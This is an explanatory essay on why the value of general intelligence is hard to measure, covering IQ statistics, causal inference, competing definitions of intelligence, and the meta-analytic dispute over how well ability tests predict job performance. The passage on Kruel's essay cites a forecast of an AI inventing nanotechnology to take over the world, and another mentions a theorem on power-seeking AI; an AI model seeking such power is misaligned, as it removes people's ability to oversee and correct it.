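# Why the value of general intelligence is hard to measure

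## The question and the terms needed to ask it

General intelligence is the broad ability to learn, reason and solve problems across many kinds of task. Psychologists have measured it with tests for more than a century, and employers and universities choose among applicants partly by these tests or similar ones. It is a separate question how much additional intelligence would help a person, a group or a machine get things done in society and the economy. People who agree about the test results still disagree about the answer, and their disagreement matters more now that engineers are trying to build machines that reason better than any human.

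In 2021, a writer named George published the essay "Against intelligence" on LessWrong, a discussion site whose users take a close interest in advanced AI. He argued against the belief that better thinking is the key to most problems. He was not convinced that intelligence is very useful for much beyond chess, Go and a few other small exceptions. He cited the history of science, the grip of established elites on power, and the trouble a machine would have understanding people. Near the end, he conceded that "a data-backed answer is impossible to give" on this topic. The question breaks up into a thousand subproblems, and solving them might take experiments that nobody could ever run for lack of time and resources, and perhaps for ethical reasons.

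If no data can settle how useful intelligence is, as George conceded, then his doubt has no more data behind it than the belief he was attacking. He partly admitted this, saying that he could not disprove the other view and held his own with very little confidence. His claim that no data can settle the question is still worth examining separately, because it is more definite than his doubt. We can ask which experiments are out of reach, why they are, and whether anything else could take their place.

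George also had trouble with evidence in a related post, "Intelligence is probably not that good", where he made the firmer claim that intelligence correlates with money and social status but causes neither. A commenter objected that a long article on this subject should address the research literature, which finds that IQ correlates with many good outcomes. George offered to withdraw the claim if anyone could cite work showing that IQ causes wealth or status, and does so more than a person's family or country of birth. The responses included Bill Gates's score on the SAT, the American college admissions test. George then retracted the post, conceding that he had written mainly from memory and lacked the literature to support his position, but added that he had found no evidence against it either.

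His standard was too high in one respect, because intelligence could have a real effect on income and still matter less than being born in a rich country. But his demand for causal evidence was fair, and people who think intelligence matters have to meet it too. Gates's test score is no evidence of what Gates would have built with a lower one. Even the scores and fortunes of a million people would not be enough by themselves, for statistical reasons.

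### g, IQ and correlation

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared children's results across school subjects and found that every pair of subjects correlated positively. Children who did well in French tended to do well in English and mathematics and, less strongly, at telling musical pitches apart. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many sets of mental tests. The statistical factor that summarises it is called g. Some tests depend on g more than others. For example, repeating a string of digits backwards depends on it more than repeating them forwards, which takes less rearranging in the head. On a typical test, g accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people.

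An IQ is a test score on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and roughly one in 44 scores above 130. Scores from a full set of tests correlate very closely with g (above 0.95 for one widely used set), so researchers commonly treat IQ as an estimate of g.

An IQ score ranks a person relative to other people. A score of 100 is the middle of the population, and a score of 110 is higher than about three-quarters of it. A person with an IQ of 140 doesn't necessarily do twice as much thinking as a person with an IQ of 70, so the scale is awkward to extend to machines.

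It is also unclear what g measures. Spearman thought it was a single underlying ability. His contemporary Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without one, if each test drew on its own sample of a very large number of independent mental processes and the samples overlapped. An employer who only wants to predict who will do well can ignore this dispute, but it matters to an experimenter who wants to raise intelligence, because on Thomson's account there may be no one thing to raise. In arguments about AI, "intelligence" often has a much wider meaning, the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that by this standard Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

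A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two measures follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, they rise together in a perfect straight line. At 0, knowing one doesn't improve a straight-line prediction of the other. Researchers in England estimated children's g at age 11 and compared it with their marks in national examinations at 16. The correlation was 0.77 for mathematics and 0.42 for art. Squaring *r* gives the share of the differences in one measure that the other accounts for, so the g estimates accounted for about 59 percent of the differences in mathematics marks and 18 percent in art.

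Squaring a modest correlation can make it look negligible. Suppose test scores correlate with performance in some job at 0.30. The square is 0.09, which means that scores account for 9 percent of the variance in performance. Yet with the same correlation, we would expect 67 percent of the top-scoring fifth to perform above average, compared with 33 percent of the bottom fifth. We would also expect a worker who scores 15 IQ points higher than another to perform 0.30 of a standard deviation better on average. The 9 percent that a sceptic might quote and the two-to-one ratio that a believer might quote are both correct descriptions of the same correlation.

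### From correlation to causal effect

The English children took their ability tests five years before their examinations, so the examination marks cannot have caused the test scores. Something else could still have caused both. Children with bigger feet read better than children with smaller feet, even though foot size has no effect on reading, because older children have bigger feet and have also had more years of reading. Age is a confounder here, which means that it influences both things and so creates a correlation between them. For intelligence, an obvious possible confounder is family wealth. Rich parents may be able to give a child conditions that raise test scores, and may also know people who can offer the child a job.

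A mediator, unlike a confounder, lies on the path from cause to outcome. An alarm clock gets a worker to the office on time by waking her at seven, so waking is the mediator. If a researcher compares workers with and without alarm clocks, but only among those who woke at seven, the clocks will seem to make no difference because everyone in the comparison woke at the same time. Schooling may be a mediator for intelligence. If bright people earn more because they stay in education longer, then comparing only people with equal schooling hides part of the effect of intelligence on earnings. A researcher should therefore adjust for confounders but not mediators, which is hard to do when nobody is sure which variables are which.

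Everyone in the dispute wants to know the causal effect of intelligence, meaning how much an outcome would change if intelligence alone changed. Suppose Y(100) is a person's lifetime earnings if her IQ is 100, and Y(110) is her lifetime earnings if it is 110, with the same parents and the same birthplace. The effect of the ten points is Y(110) − Y(100). She lives only one of these lives. The other is the unobserved alternative, and no amount of data about her can show what she would have earned in it.

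The usual substitute is to compare different people, some at 110 and some at 100. The gap between their average earnings has two parts:

*observed gap = effect of the ten points + gap that would have existed anyway*

The last term is the difference in earnings the two groups would have had if everyone in them had scored 100. In an invented example, people who score 110 earn 46,000 a year on average and people who score 100 earn 40,000. If the people who score 110 would have earned 43,000 even without the extra points, thanks to their families, then the points are worth 3,000 and the raw difference of 6,000 is twice their value. The raw difference could also be too small. The correlation is the same in either case, so a larger sample doesn't help.

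George had discussed the unobserved alternative in an earlier essay, *Artificial general intelligence is here and it's useless*, which contrasts an AI that detects cancer with one that cures it. The detector is fairly easy to train because doctors can find out later, by waiting or by using a more expensive test, which patients had the disease. An AI that cures cancer can't be trained on known answers in the same way, because if a patient dies under one treatment, nobody can go back and try another to find out what would have worked.

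That is true of a single patient, but medicine gets round it by running trials on large groups. Doctors give the treatment to half the patients, chosen at random, so the two halves are alike on average in age, severity of illness and everything else, including things nobody thought to record. Each half then stands in for the other's unobserved alternative, and the last term in the equation above drops out, apart from random error that shrinks as the groups grow. The trial gives an average effect rather than the effect on any one patient, but that is still an answer based on data. So if data can't show the value of intelligence, the missing alternative can't be the whole reason, and the difficulty must lie in running the trial.

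### The ideal experiment

Suppose an experimenter could raise intelligence at will. She enrols a few thousand infants and tosses a coin for each. If it lands heads, she adds ten points to the IQ the child would otherwise have had. She changes nothing else about the child or the family. She doesn't interfere with what the extra points lead to, such as more years at university or a different circle of friends, because these are mediators and therefore part of the effect. She follows everyone for fifty or sixty years and records how they fare. She then repeats the experiment with children who would have scored 85, or 140, and again with half the country receiving the points instead of one child in a thousand.

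Ten starting levels, twenty kinds of work and five sizes of treated group make a thousand combinations, which matches George's number. They would not need a thousand separate trials, because one trial could enrol children at many levels and record their income, health and influence together. Kinds of work are harder to test because intelligence affects which job a person ends up in. Comparing treated surgeons only with untreated surgeons therefore repeats the mistake of comparing only the workers who woke at seven. To learn what ten points are worth in surgery, the experimenter would also have to assign careers.

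A single run of the experiment would not need to be especially large. If ten points raised income by a fifth of a standard deviation, about 400 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard. Detecting an effect half that size would take about 1,600 per group. Researchers have already followed larger groups from birth into middle age, so neither the size nor the long wait would be unprecedented. Lack of resources therefore looks like the weakest of the grounds George gave, at least for people near the average and for effects on the individual. The main thing the experimenter lacks is the treatment, and each of the other obstacles removes a different part of the design.

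| Part of the ideal experiment | What removes it |
|---|---|
| Agreement on what to raise and what to record | Definition: people mean different things by intelligence and by success |
| An accurate record of how well each person did | Measurement: the criterion, meaning the yardstick of success, is often something as rough as a supervisor's rating |
| Two groups alike in everything but intelligence | Confounding: outside an experiment, high scorers also differ in family, schooling and personality |
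| The coin toss | Forbidden or infeasible experiments: nobody can add ten points to a healthy child on demand, and ethics would rule out many attempts |
| A run at every level | Extreme cases: very few people score near the top, and no human being scores beyond it |
| Runs with a few people treated and with nearly everyone treated | Group effects: one person's gain may be another's loss, or may help others too |
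| A result that carries over from one setting to another | Other limiting inputs: where time or materials set the pace, extra thinking adds less |
| An answer for every case | Parts no test reaches: some of the question concerns minds and societies that do not yet exist |

George's claim is strictly correct, since nobody is going to run this experiment in full, but researchers may still learn something from an imperfect version. They may find a historical accident that did something similar to random assignment, or have plenty of data on people with an IQ of 110 even if they have none on people at 160. George was also inconsistent about how strong his claim was. Replying to a comment under "Against intelligence" about how much really effective thinking could achieve, he wrote that nobody could scientifically prove or disprove the matter. In the next sentence he said that it can't be observed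 *yet*, and that people would probably see it play out this century.

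## What counts as intelligence and what counts as value

Anyone who describes a child's gain in intelligence as ten IQ points has already chosen a definition of intelligence and a scale for measuring it. People who argue about how useful intelligence is, especially in machines, often use a different definition, and how useful they find it depends on the definition. Under one popular definition, the usefulness of intelligence follows almost entirely from the definition itself.

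### Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

After surveying some 70 informal definitions, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that acts, such as a person, an animal or a program. They then turned the sentence into a formula:

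*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E*

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence score. The agent, π, is a rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, such as a game or a puzzle, returns an observation and a reward after each action. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

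K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think intelligent reasoners favour simple explanations. For example, a sensible person would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

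Nobody can calculate an agent's exact Υ, because no procedure finds K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as purely theoretical and unsuitable for testing real agents directly. A worse problem for anyone who wants to know what intelligence is worth is that the measure makes intelligence useful by definition. A higher Υ means more reward across the weighted set of environments, so no observation could count against the claim that intelligence, defined this way, helps an agent achieve its goals.

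One objection to Legg and Hutter's approach is that a gigantic look-up table of prepared answers could seem intelligent without doing any thinking. They reply that an agent with a very high Υ can, "by definition", operate successfully in a wide range of environments, and that they don't care how it does so. Ignoring the method makes sense for engineers who want to build capable machines. Psychologists sometimes define intelligence similarly. Robert Sternberg, for example, described "successful intelligence" as skill in achieving whatever you want from life within your own society.

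However, an agent with a higher Υ can still do worse in a particular environment, because Υ is a total over all environments. The chess computer Deep Blue can only play chess, so it has a lower Υ than a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked, but it would still beat that program at chess. A country's economy is also just one complicated environment with a tiny weight in the total, so whether an agent with a high Υ would prosper there is an empirical question.

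Even in a single environment, the intelligent choice can be the wrong one. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to say yes every time, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and survive.

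Patel's remark about Stalin grew out of a conversation in which he had defined intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power. The two concepts also overlap in the technical literature. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that in a leading theorem about power-seeking AI, power means the ability to achieve a range of goals, which is almost exactly how Legg and Hutter define intelligence. Under both definitions, the warning that a more intelligent machine would be more powerful is nearly true by definition.

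Patel himself thinks that power comes mostly from authority and trust. Trump is powerful, on his account, because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he leads as legitimate. One reader asked in reply whether Trump would be better at achieving his goals with ten more IQ points. That is a real question, because Trump's IQ and his success are separate things and either could change without the other. (How well leaders score on tests is another matter, on which there is some evidence.)

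### Definitions that leave something to measure

To avoid the circle, we have to define intelligence without mentioning success. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) attempts this by measuring the computing capacity that makes it possible to achieve goals, without specifying any goals. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compared six definitions and thought the one based on the ability to predict was the most promising. But he then added the ability to benefit from one's predictions, which brings back the circle by putting part of the value into the definition.

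The factor g avoids the circle because researchers can calculate it without knowing the test-takers' incomes, so its correlation with income could have turned out to be zero. However, the AI researcher François Chollet points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that psychologists check a test partly by seeing whether it predicts things that people value, such as doing well at school. We should therefore be a little less impressed when an established test predicts school marks than when it predicts something its designers never considered.

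The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses "general intelligence" to mean the ability that lets humans learn a huge variety of tasks for which evolution gave them no instinct, and which chimpanzees have to a much smaller degree. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside it. Yudkowsky argues that g is the wrong thing to study to understand this ability, because g describes differences among humans. Similarly, someone trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay up, rather than why some pigeons fly faster than others.

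These two kinds of intelligence could have very different values. Differences in flying speed might hardly affect which pigeons find food, even though a pigeon that couldn't fly would probably starve. Similarly, differences in IQ could have little effect on people's incomes even if the ability that separates humans from chimpanzees has an enormous effect. Comparisons between species have their own problems, but a weak correlation between IQ and income among humans doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question.

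Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with large amounts of training data. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions took only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

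On this definition, the value of intelligence depends on how often the task changes. If the task stays the same and examples are plentiful, a slow learner can catch up through practice, so the only benefit of learning faster is needing less practice. Faster learning is worth much more to someone who keeps meeting new problems. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but accepts that learning efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Chollet doesn't present his definition as the only correct one.

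Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's universal scale and compares intelligence to physical fitness. If we tested people at running, swimming and sit-ups, we would expect the results to correlate, and we could extract a general fitness factor from them. But a person with a high score on that factor would still be helpless on the surface of Venus. Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence likewise applies only to a chosen range of tasks, and that the value of one range over another is "entirely subjective".

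In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that machines fit on a single scale. They expect AI systems to be superhuman at some tasks and worse than humans at others, and to occasionally make mistakes that few people would make. Any overall score depends on how much weight each task gets, and they see no way to choose the weights that isn't arbitrary. In an invented example, system A scores 90 at mathematics and 30 at planning, while system B scores 60 and 50. With equal weights, A leads 60 to 55. If planning counts three times as much as mathematics, B leads 52.5 to 45. In an essay discussed in The New Atlantis, the technology writer Kevin Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

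Kelly's conclusion is too strong. If one system beats another at every task, it ranks higher whatever the weights, so some comparisons are still possible. We can also ask what better planning is worth without deciding how to combine planning and mathematics into one measure. But if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, people who ask what more intelligence would do for a machine need to say which abilities they mean.

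Chen describes how the philosopher Rudolf Carnap studied a similar long dispute over the meaning of "probability". He found that people used the word to mean both how strongly the evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run. No broader concept covered both, so people had to say which they meant. The same approach works for "intelligence". Its different definitions give us several questions, and data can help answer most of them.

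### Intelligence as an explanation

Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong user who doubted many of the forecasts made there, complained in *The Futility of Intelligence* that people use the word "intelligence" as if it were an explanation. He thought it explained no more than "magic" would. Saying that an AI would have an advantage because of its intelligence, he argued, doesn't help anyone predict anything new about the AI. Kruel suggested deleting the word to see what was lost. A forecast that an AI will use superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and take over the world becomes a forecast that it will invent nanotechnology and take over the world.

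One commenter replied that the deletion works only because the sentence already names the plan. Suppose the forecast is instead that the AI will take over by doing something no human can foresee. Most unforeseeable actions would achieve nothing, so we need a word for whatever lets the AI find one that works. Another commenter compared intelligence to iron ore before modern chemistry. People could identify the ore only as the kind of rock that yields iron, which explained nothing but was still worth knowing.

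The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, compared "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast rules out a head start or lazy rivals, and saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent likewise rules out luck, larger numbers and better weapons. Another commenter asked how anyone could tell skill from luck, since one of sixteen equally able generals would be expected to win four even battles in a row by chance. Alexander answered that if skill and luck were equally likely beforehand, the four wins would make skill about 93 percent likely. If instead only one general in sixteen has such skill, and those who have it always win, a general with four wins has only a slightly better than even chance of being one of them.

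The comparison with speed works because we can time a cheetah running alone, and so measure its speed without using its record of wins. An intelligence test could do the same for a military general's intelligence, provided we don't use his victories to calculate his score.

In *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'*, Kruel said that nobody could estimate the probability or size of an AI's advantage from a concept as vague as intelligence. He compared using the concept to how *Star Trek* writers put the word "tech" into a script whenever they needed to resolve a plot, and left consultants to fill in the details. He was right that we can't estimate the size of an advantage from the word alone. But we can estimate it from a test score, at least for people, once we know how closely the score correlates with the outcome.

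### Which value?

"Useful" is as ambiguous as "intelligent", partly because the person who has the intelligence may not be the one who benefits. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Patel argues that having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. A study of inventors' incomes would leave out most of the value of their intelligence.

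The value of all the intelligence people already have also differs from the value of a little more. Under "Against intelligence", a commenter objected that George's view did not explain the success of *Homo sapiens*. George replied that this depended on how many problems remained that intelligence could solve, and guessed that there were not many. Both could be right, because intelligence may have brought humanity most of what it has, and the next increase may still bring little.

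The value of intelligence also depends on the starting level and the kind of success being measured. In the discussion of Kruel's essay, one commenter suspected that very high IQs tend to make people lonely, and noted that most studies concern people near the middle of the range. Another cited research in which earnings kept rising with IQ among very able men. The first replied that money and patents don't necessarily make people happy or socially integrated. The earnings figures couldn't settle the disagreement because the two commenters were arguing about different outcomes.

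Finally, the answer can depend on how long we measure. Legg and Hutter describe an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points per round. A second agent explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 point per round. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 points and the second has 36. The second catches up at round 640 and then pulls ahead. A study of graduates in their first year of work could similarly underrate those who spend that year learning and do better later.

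Two researchers can therefore disagree completely without disputing a single number. Suppose that a study has somehow removed all confounding and found what people would earn on average at each level of IQ. These figures are invented:

| IQ | Average yearly earnings |
|---|---|
| 70 | 12,000 |
| 85 | 28,000 |
| 100 | 40,000 |
| 115 | 43,000 |
| 130 | 44,000 |

The first researcher compares the lowest and highest scores in the table. Earnings rise by 32,000 over 60 points, or 8,000 for every 15 points, and she reports that intelligence is extremely valuable. Her colleague calculates that 15 more points would add only 1,000 a year, or about 2 percent, for someone who already has 115, and he reports that extra intelligence is hardly worth having. A larger sample would make each of them more confident but wouldn't settle their disagreement, because she has estimated the average value of intelligence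 and he has estimated its marginal value.

Which figure matters depends on the decision. A health ministry that wants to protect children from a poison that would lower their IQ from 85 to 70 should look at the first two rows, where the difference is 16,000 a year. People deciding whether to pay for a treatment that would raise their IQ from 115 to 130 should look at the last two. The table does not cover what a machine more intelligent than any human could earn.

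## Why the correlation with job performance keeps changing

Psychologists who study hiring measure intelligence with a test, and they usually measure success by asking supervisors how well people do their jobs. The correlation between the two is the validity of the test. The best-known estimate of validity has fallen by more than half since 1998, even though these psychologists rarely argue about definitions and researchers have collected both measures for tens of thousands of workers.

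In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised 85 years of research on hiring methods and estimated the correlation between intelligence test scores and job performance at 0.51. In 2022, *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, lowered the estimate to 0.31. In 2023, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* put it at 0.22, using only studies from this century (153 samples, with 40,740 people). If the correlation is 0.51, we would expect 79 percent of the top-scoring fifth of applicants to perform above average, compared with 62 percent if it is 0.22.

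All three figures come from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. The average correlations observed in those studies were 0.28, 0.24 and 0.16. Statistical corrections raised these averages to the three figures, and most of the argument has been about the corrections.

### The two corrections

The first correction is for unreliable ratings. When two supervisors rate the same workers independently, their ratings typically correlate at only 0.5 to 0.7. This correlation is the reliability of the ratings, and it estimates how much of the variance in one supervisor's ratings reflects something that both supervisors can see. The remainder is error. Random error has no correlation with test scores, so it dilutes the correlation between scores and ratings. Dividing by the square root of the reliability reverses the dilution:

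*corrected r = r / √reliability*

An observed correlation of 0.25 with a reliability of 0.60 becomes 0.25 / 0.775, or 0.32.

The second correction is for range restriction, the narrower spread of scores in a selected group. Height predicts weight fairly well among adults in general, but it would hardly do so in a regiment that admitted only men between 180 and 183 centimetres tall. Similarly, if a firm hires only high scorers, its employees' scores will be close together and will predict little about who does the job best. The test could still have been a good guide to choosing among the applicants. When the firm has hired people by their test scores, the correction is:

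*corrected r = U × r / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))*

U is the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the employees' scores. If the employees' scores are 0.67 times as spread out as the applicants', U is about 1.49 and the correlation rises from 0.32 to 0.45. If they are 0.95 times as spread out, U is about 1.05 and the correlation rises only to 0.34.

Researchers usually don't know this ratio. In most validity studies they test people who already work for the firm, because that is quicker than testing applicants and waiting to see how well they do the job. They can calculate the spread of the employees' scores, but nobody tested the applicants the firm turned away, and many studies don't record how the firm chose its staff.

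### Why Sackett's group dropped the second correction

Hunter's figure came from 515 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of tests that the US Employment Service used to advise job seekers. In most of the studies, researchers tested current employees. In the others, the Service tested applicants but didn't show employers the scores. Hunter therefore didn't know the spread of applicants' scores for any particular job. He pooled the employees from all the jobs, treated their combined spread as the applicants' spread, and got a ratio of 0.67.

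Sackett and colleagues think that a ratio as low as 0.67 is almost impossible when employers never saw the scores. A firm that hires by interview narrows the spread of test scores only to the extent that people who interview well also score well on the test. If a firm hires the better half of its applicants by the test itself, the spread among those hired is 0.60 of the spread among all applicants. If it hires the better half by another measure that correlates with the test at 0.50, the ratio is 0.92. Sackett's group found no common hiring method that correlated with intelligence tests more strongly than that. To reach 0.67, a firm would need a measure that correlated with the test at 0.80, and would have to hire only one applicant in twenty. A later set of 264 studies of the same battery, run in much the same way, gave a ratio of 0.94.

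The group thought other researchers had overcorrected in a different way. A European meta-analysis from 2003 covered 120 studies but had an estimate of U for only 20 of them. It applied the average of those estimates, 1.61, to every study, although about 78 percent of the studies had tested current employees. This helped raise the correlation from an observed 0.29 to 0.62. For about half of the 20 studies, the meta-analysis had calculated U from the share of applicants hired, which makes sense only if the firm chose people by the test alone. Data from 174 American colleges show that this method can overestimate U. The colleges offered places to 62 percent of applicants on average, which would imply a U of 1.54 if they had selected by SAT scores alone, but the actual average was 1.2.

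Sackett's group admitted that they had used these methods themselves and taught them to students. In their 2022 paper, the only correction they made to the figure for intelligence tests was for unreliable ratings, because they considered a small underestimate better than a large overestimate. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* also corrected for range restriction, but only in the studies that had tested applicants.

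Dropping the correction for range restriction accounts for most of the fall from 0.51 to 0.31. Hunter's 0.51 applied only to jobs of medium complexity, where the observed correlation was 0.28. Across all the jobs in those early studies, the observed correlation was 0.25, which Hunter's two corrections raise to 0.45. Without the correction for range restriction, the 0.45 falls to 0.32. Adding the later studies and two European meta-analyses lowers it to 0.31.

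### The case for correcting

The critics replied that employers select for intelligence whether or not they use a test. Kulikowski, in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, pointed out that firms ask for educational qualifications and hold interviews, and that both partly reflect intelligence. People also move towards jobs that suit their abilities. Ones and Viswesvaran, in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, added that firms dismiss some of their weakest workers and promote some of their best, which narrows the spread of test scores from both ends. Each of these processes may correlate only modestly with test scores, but together they could narrow the spread more than any single hiring method would.

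There is also some indirect evidence that range restriction is not much worse in studies of applicants than in studies of current employees. If it were, we would expect lower observed correlations in the applicant studies. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, cited a meta-analysis that found nearly the same correlation in both, 0.23 for applicants and 0.21 for employees. Ones and Viswesvaran also objected that Sackett's group had not used the figures in the test battery's manual, which gives the spread of scores in every sample.

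*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) described hiring practices that would greatly restrict the range. Sackett's group replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023) that such practices are uncommon, and that they favour correcting for range restriction whenever a study reports the necessary information.

Hunter's critics also object that he used the spread of scores in the whole workforce, when the applicants for any one job may be more alike. His defenders reply that the difference is small. Sackett himself found in 1994, with a different colleague, that applicants' scores were on average only about 10 percent less spread out than the workforce's. Adjusting for that raises Hunter's ratio from 0.67 to about 0.74 and lowers the correlation from 0.45 to about 0.42. Ones and Viswesvaran think an adjustment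 of this kind would be more accurate than no correction at all.

For *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (2019), Salgado and Moscoso went back to 467 of the original technical reports on the battery. They calculated a ratio of 0.73 with Hunter's method. Christopher Berry, later one of Sackett's co-authors, had reported ratios that averaged 0.88, but Salgado and Moscoso suggested that he had left out the differences between occupations, such as the gap between the average engineer and the average packer. They also found that the reliability of the ratings was 0.70, higher than Hunter had assumed.

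The table applies the two formulas to the same observed correlation of 0.25, using reliabilities and ratios that different researchers have proposed.

| Reliability of ratings | Ratio 1.00 (no restriction) | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

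The same workers and tests can yield a correlation anywhere from 0.28 to 0.48. The full range is wider, because the formula above assumes that firms selected people by the test itself. Schmidt and two colleagues later applied a formula for indirect selection to Hunter's results, which raised the figure for jobs of medium complexity from 0.50 to 0.62.

This disagreement is partly about which question to answer. An employer choosing among applicants needs to know how well the test works among those applicants, so the narrower spread is the right one. Cucina and Hayes point out, however, that the Employment Service was advising people who might have gone into almost any kind of work. The spread of the whole workforce makes more sense for that purpose, and for finding out how much differences in intelligence matter across society.

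Applying the formula to the wider question requires a stronger assumption, though, that the straight line relating scores to performance among employees also fits people no employer hired. We almost never see how those people would have performed, except after accidents such as the scoring error that once let low-scoring recruits into the military.

### Ratings and hands-on tests

Both corrections depend on supervisors' ratings being the right criterion, which Cucina and Hayes doubt. Supervisors see only some of the work, and personal and office relationships affect their judgement. Correcting for unreliability doesn't solve this problem, because if two supervisors both overrate a cheerful employee, their agreement makes the ratings look more reliable.

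An alternative to supervisors' ratings is a hands-on test, in which an examiner watches someone carry out a task from the job, such as repairing a radio, and scores each step. Cucina and Hayes reanalysed a second collection of studies that Hunter had assembled, separate from the Employment Service's. Intelligence correlated at 0.49 with performance on hands-on tests (11 studies, 3,281 people) and at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings (12 studies, 3,605 people). They corrected both figures for unreliability but not for range restriction, so the dispute over range restriction does not affect the gap between them.

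A large US Army research programme, Project A, found an even bigger gap. Intelligence correlated at 0.15 with a measure based on ratings by supervisors and fellow soldiers, but at 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency (0.47 before correction for range restriction). The proficiency score combined hands-on tests, ratings and knowledge tests. The knowledge tests probably raised the correlation, because people who do well on one test tend to do well on others.

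Cucina and Hayes also mention a study of 14,892 people in which reasoning scores correlated at 0.27 with accuracy in shooting a handgun at a stationary target, which is higher than the latest estimate for overall job performance. They doubt that reasoning matters more for aiming a pistol than for doing a whole job, and they blame the job performance ratings for the lower estimate.

Sackett's group objects that a hands-on test measures what people can do when they try their hardest, whereas an employer cares about what they do on an ordinary day. Cucina and Hayes reply that researchers often tell participants the results are for research only, so they may not try especially hard. They add that personality predicted soldiers' proficiency about as well as it usually predicts performance, which would be odd if everyone had been trying their hardest.

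Production records can be used to check this, because they count what people produced in their normal work. For jobs of medium complexity, Salgado and Moscoso found that intelligence had a corrected correlation of 0.55 with work-sample tests (a kind of hands-on test), 0.44 with supervisors' ratings and 0.37 with production records. If supervisors' subjectivity were the main problem, the correlation should have been higher for production records than for ratings. The result fits the objection from Sackett's group better, but it comes from few studies, and output can also depend on things workers don't control, such as the speed of an assembly line.

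Another proposal is to keep the ratings but separate out the part that comes from the person being rated. A supervisor's rating also reflects how harsh that supervisor is with everyone, and how well the two people get on. *Do selection tests really work better than we think they do* (Foster and colleagues, 2024) argues that hiring tests predict the part that comes from the worker better than even the most optimistic earlier estimates suggest. But this doesn't show whether the qualities supervisors agree on are the ones that make a worker productive.

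### The fall since 2000

The corrections can't explain why the latest figure is so low, because the observed correlation has also fallen, from 0.24 in the older studies to 0.16 in studies from this century. Sackett's group has suggested that work has changed. Fewer people now have manufacturing jobs, which made up much of the older data, and more jobs depend on getting on with other people.

Cucina and Hayes think that changes in work should have raised the correlation. Jobs have become more complex, and intelligence tests predict performance better in complex jobs. Salgado and Moscoso's estimates were 0.32 for jobs of low complexity, 0.44 for medium and 0.50 for high. Ones and Viswesvaran, commenting on an early version of the new data, asked whether the studies had changed. By 2000, most specialists regarded the value of intelligence tests as settled, so researchers had less reason to study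 them again. A disproportionate share of the studies that did appear may have had surprising results or set out to show that a new test improved prediction. This is plausible, but Ones and Viswesvaran didn't count such studies.

The argument continues. Six of the critics co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which supports the continued use of the tests in hiring and admissions.

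Even so, the dispute does little to support George's claim that data can't answer such questions. Nobody can test the applicants whom firms rejected in 1960, so the ratio for the older studies may always be uncertain. But a large employer could test all its applicants now, hire without looking at the scores, and compare them with several measures of performance a few years later. The Employment Service did part of this decades ago.

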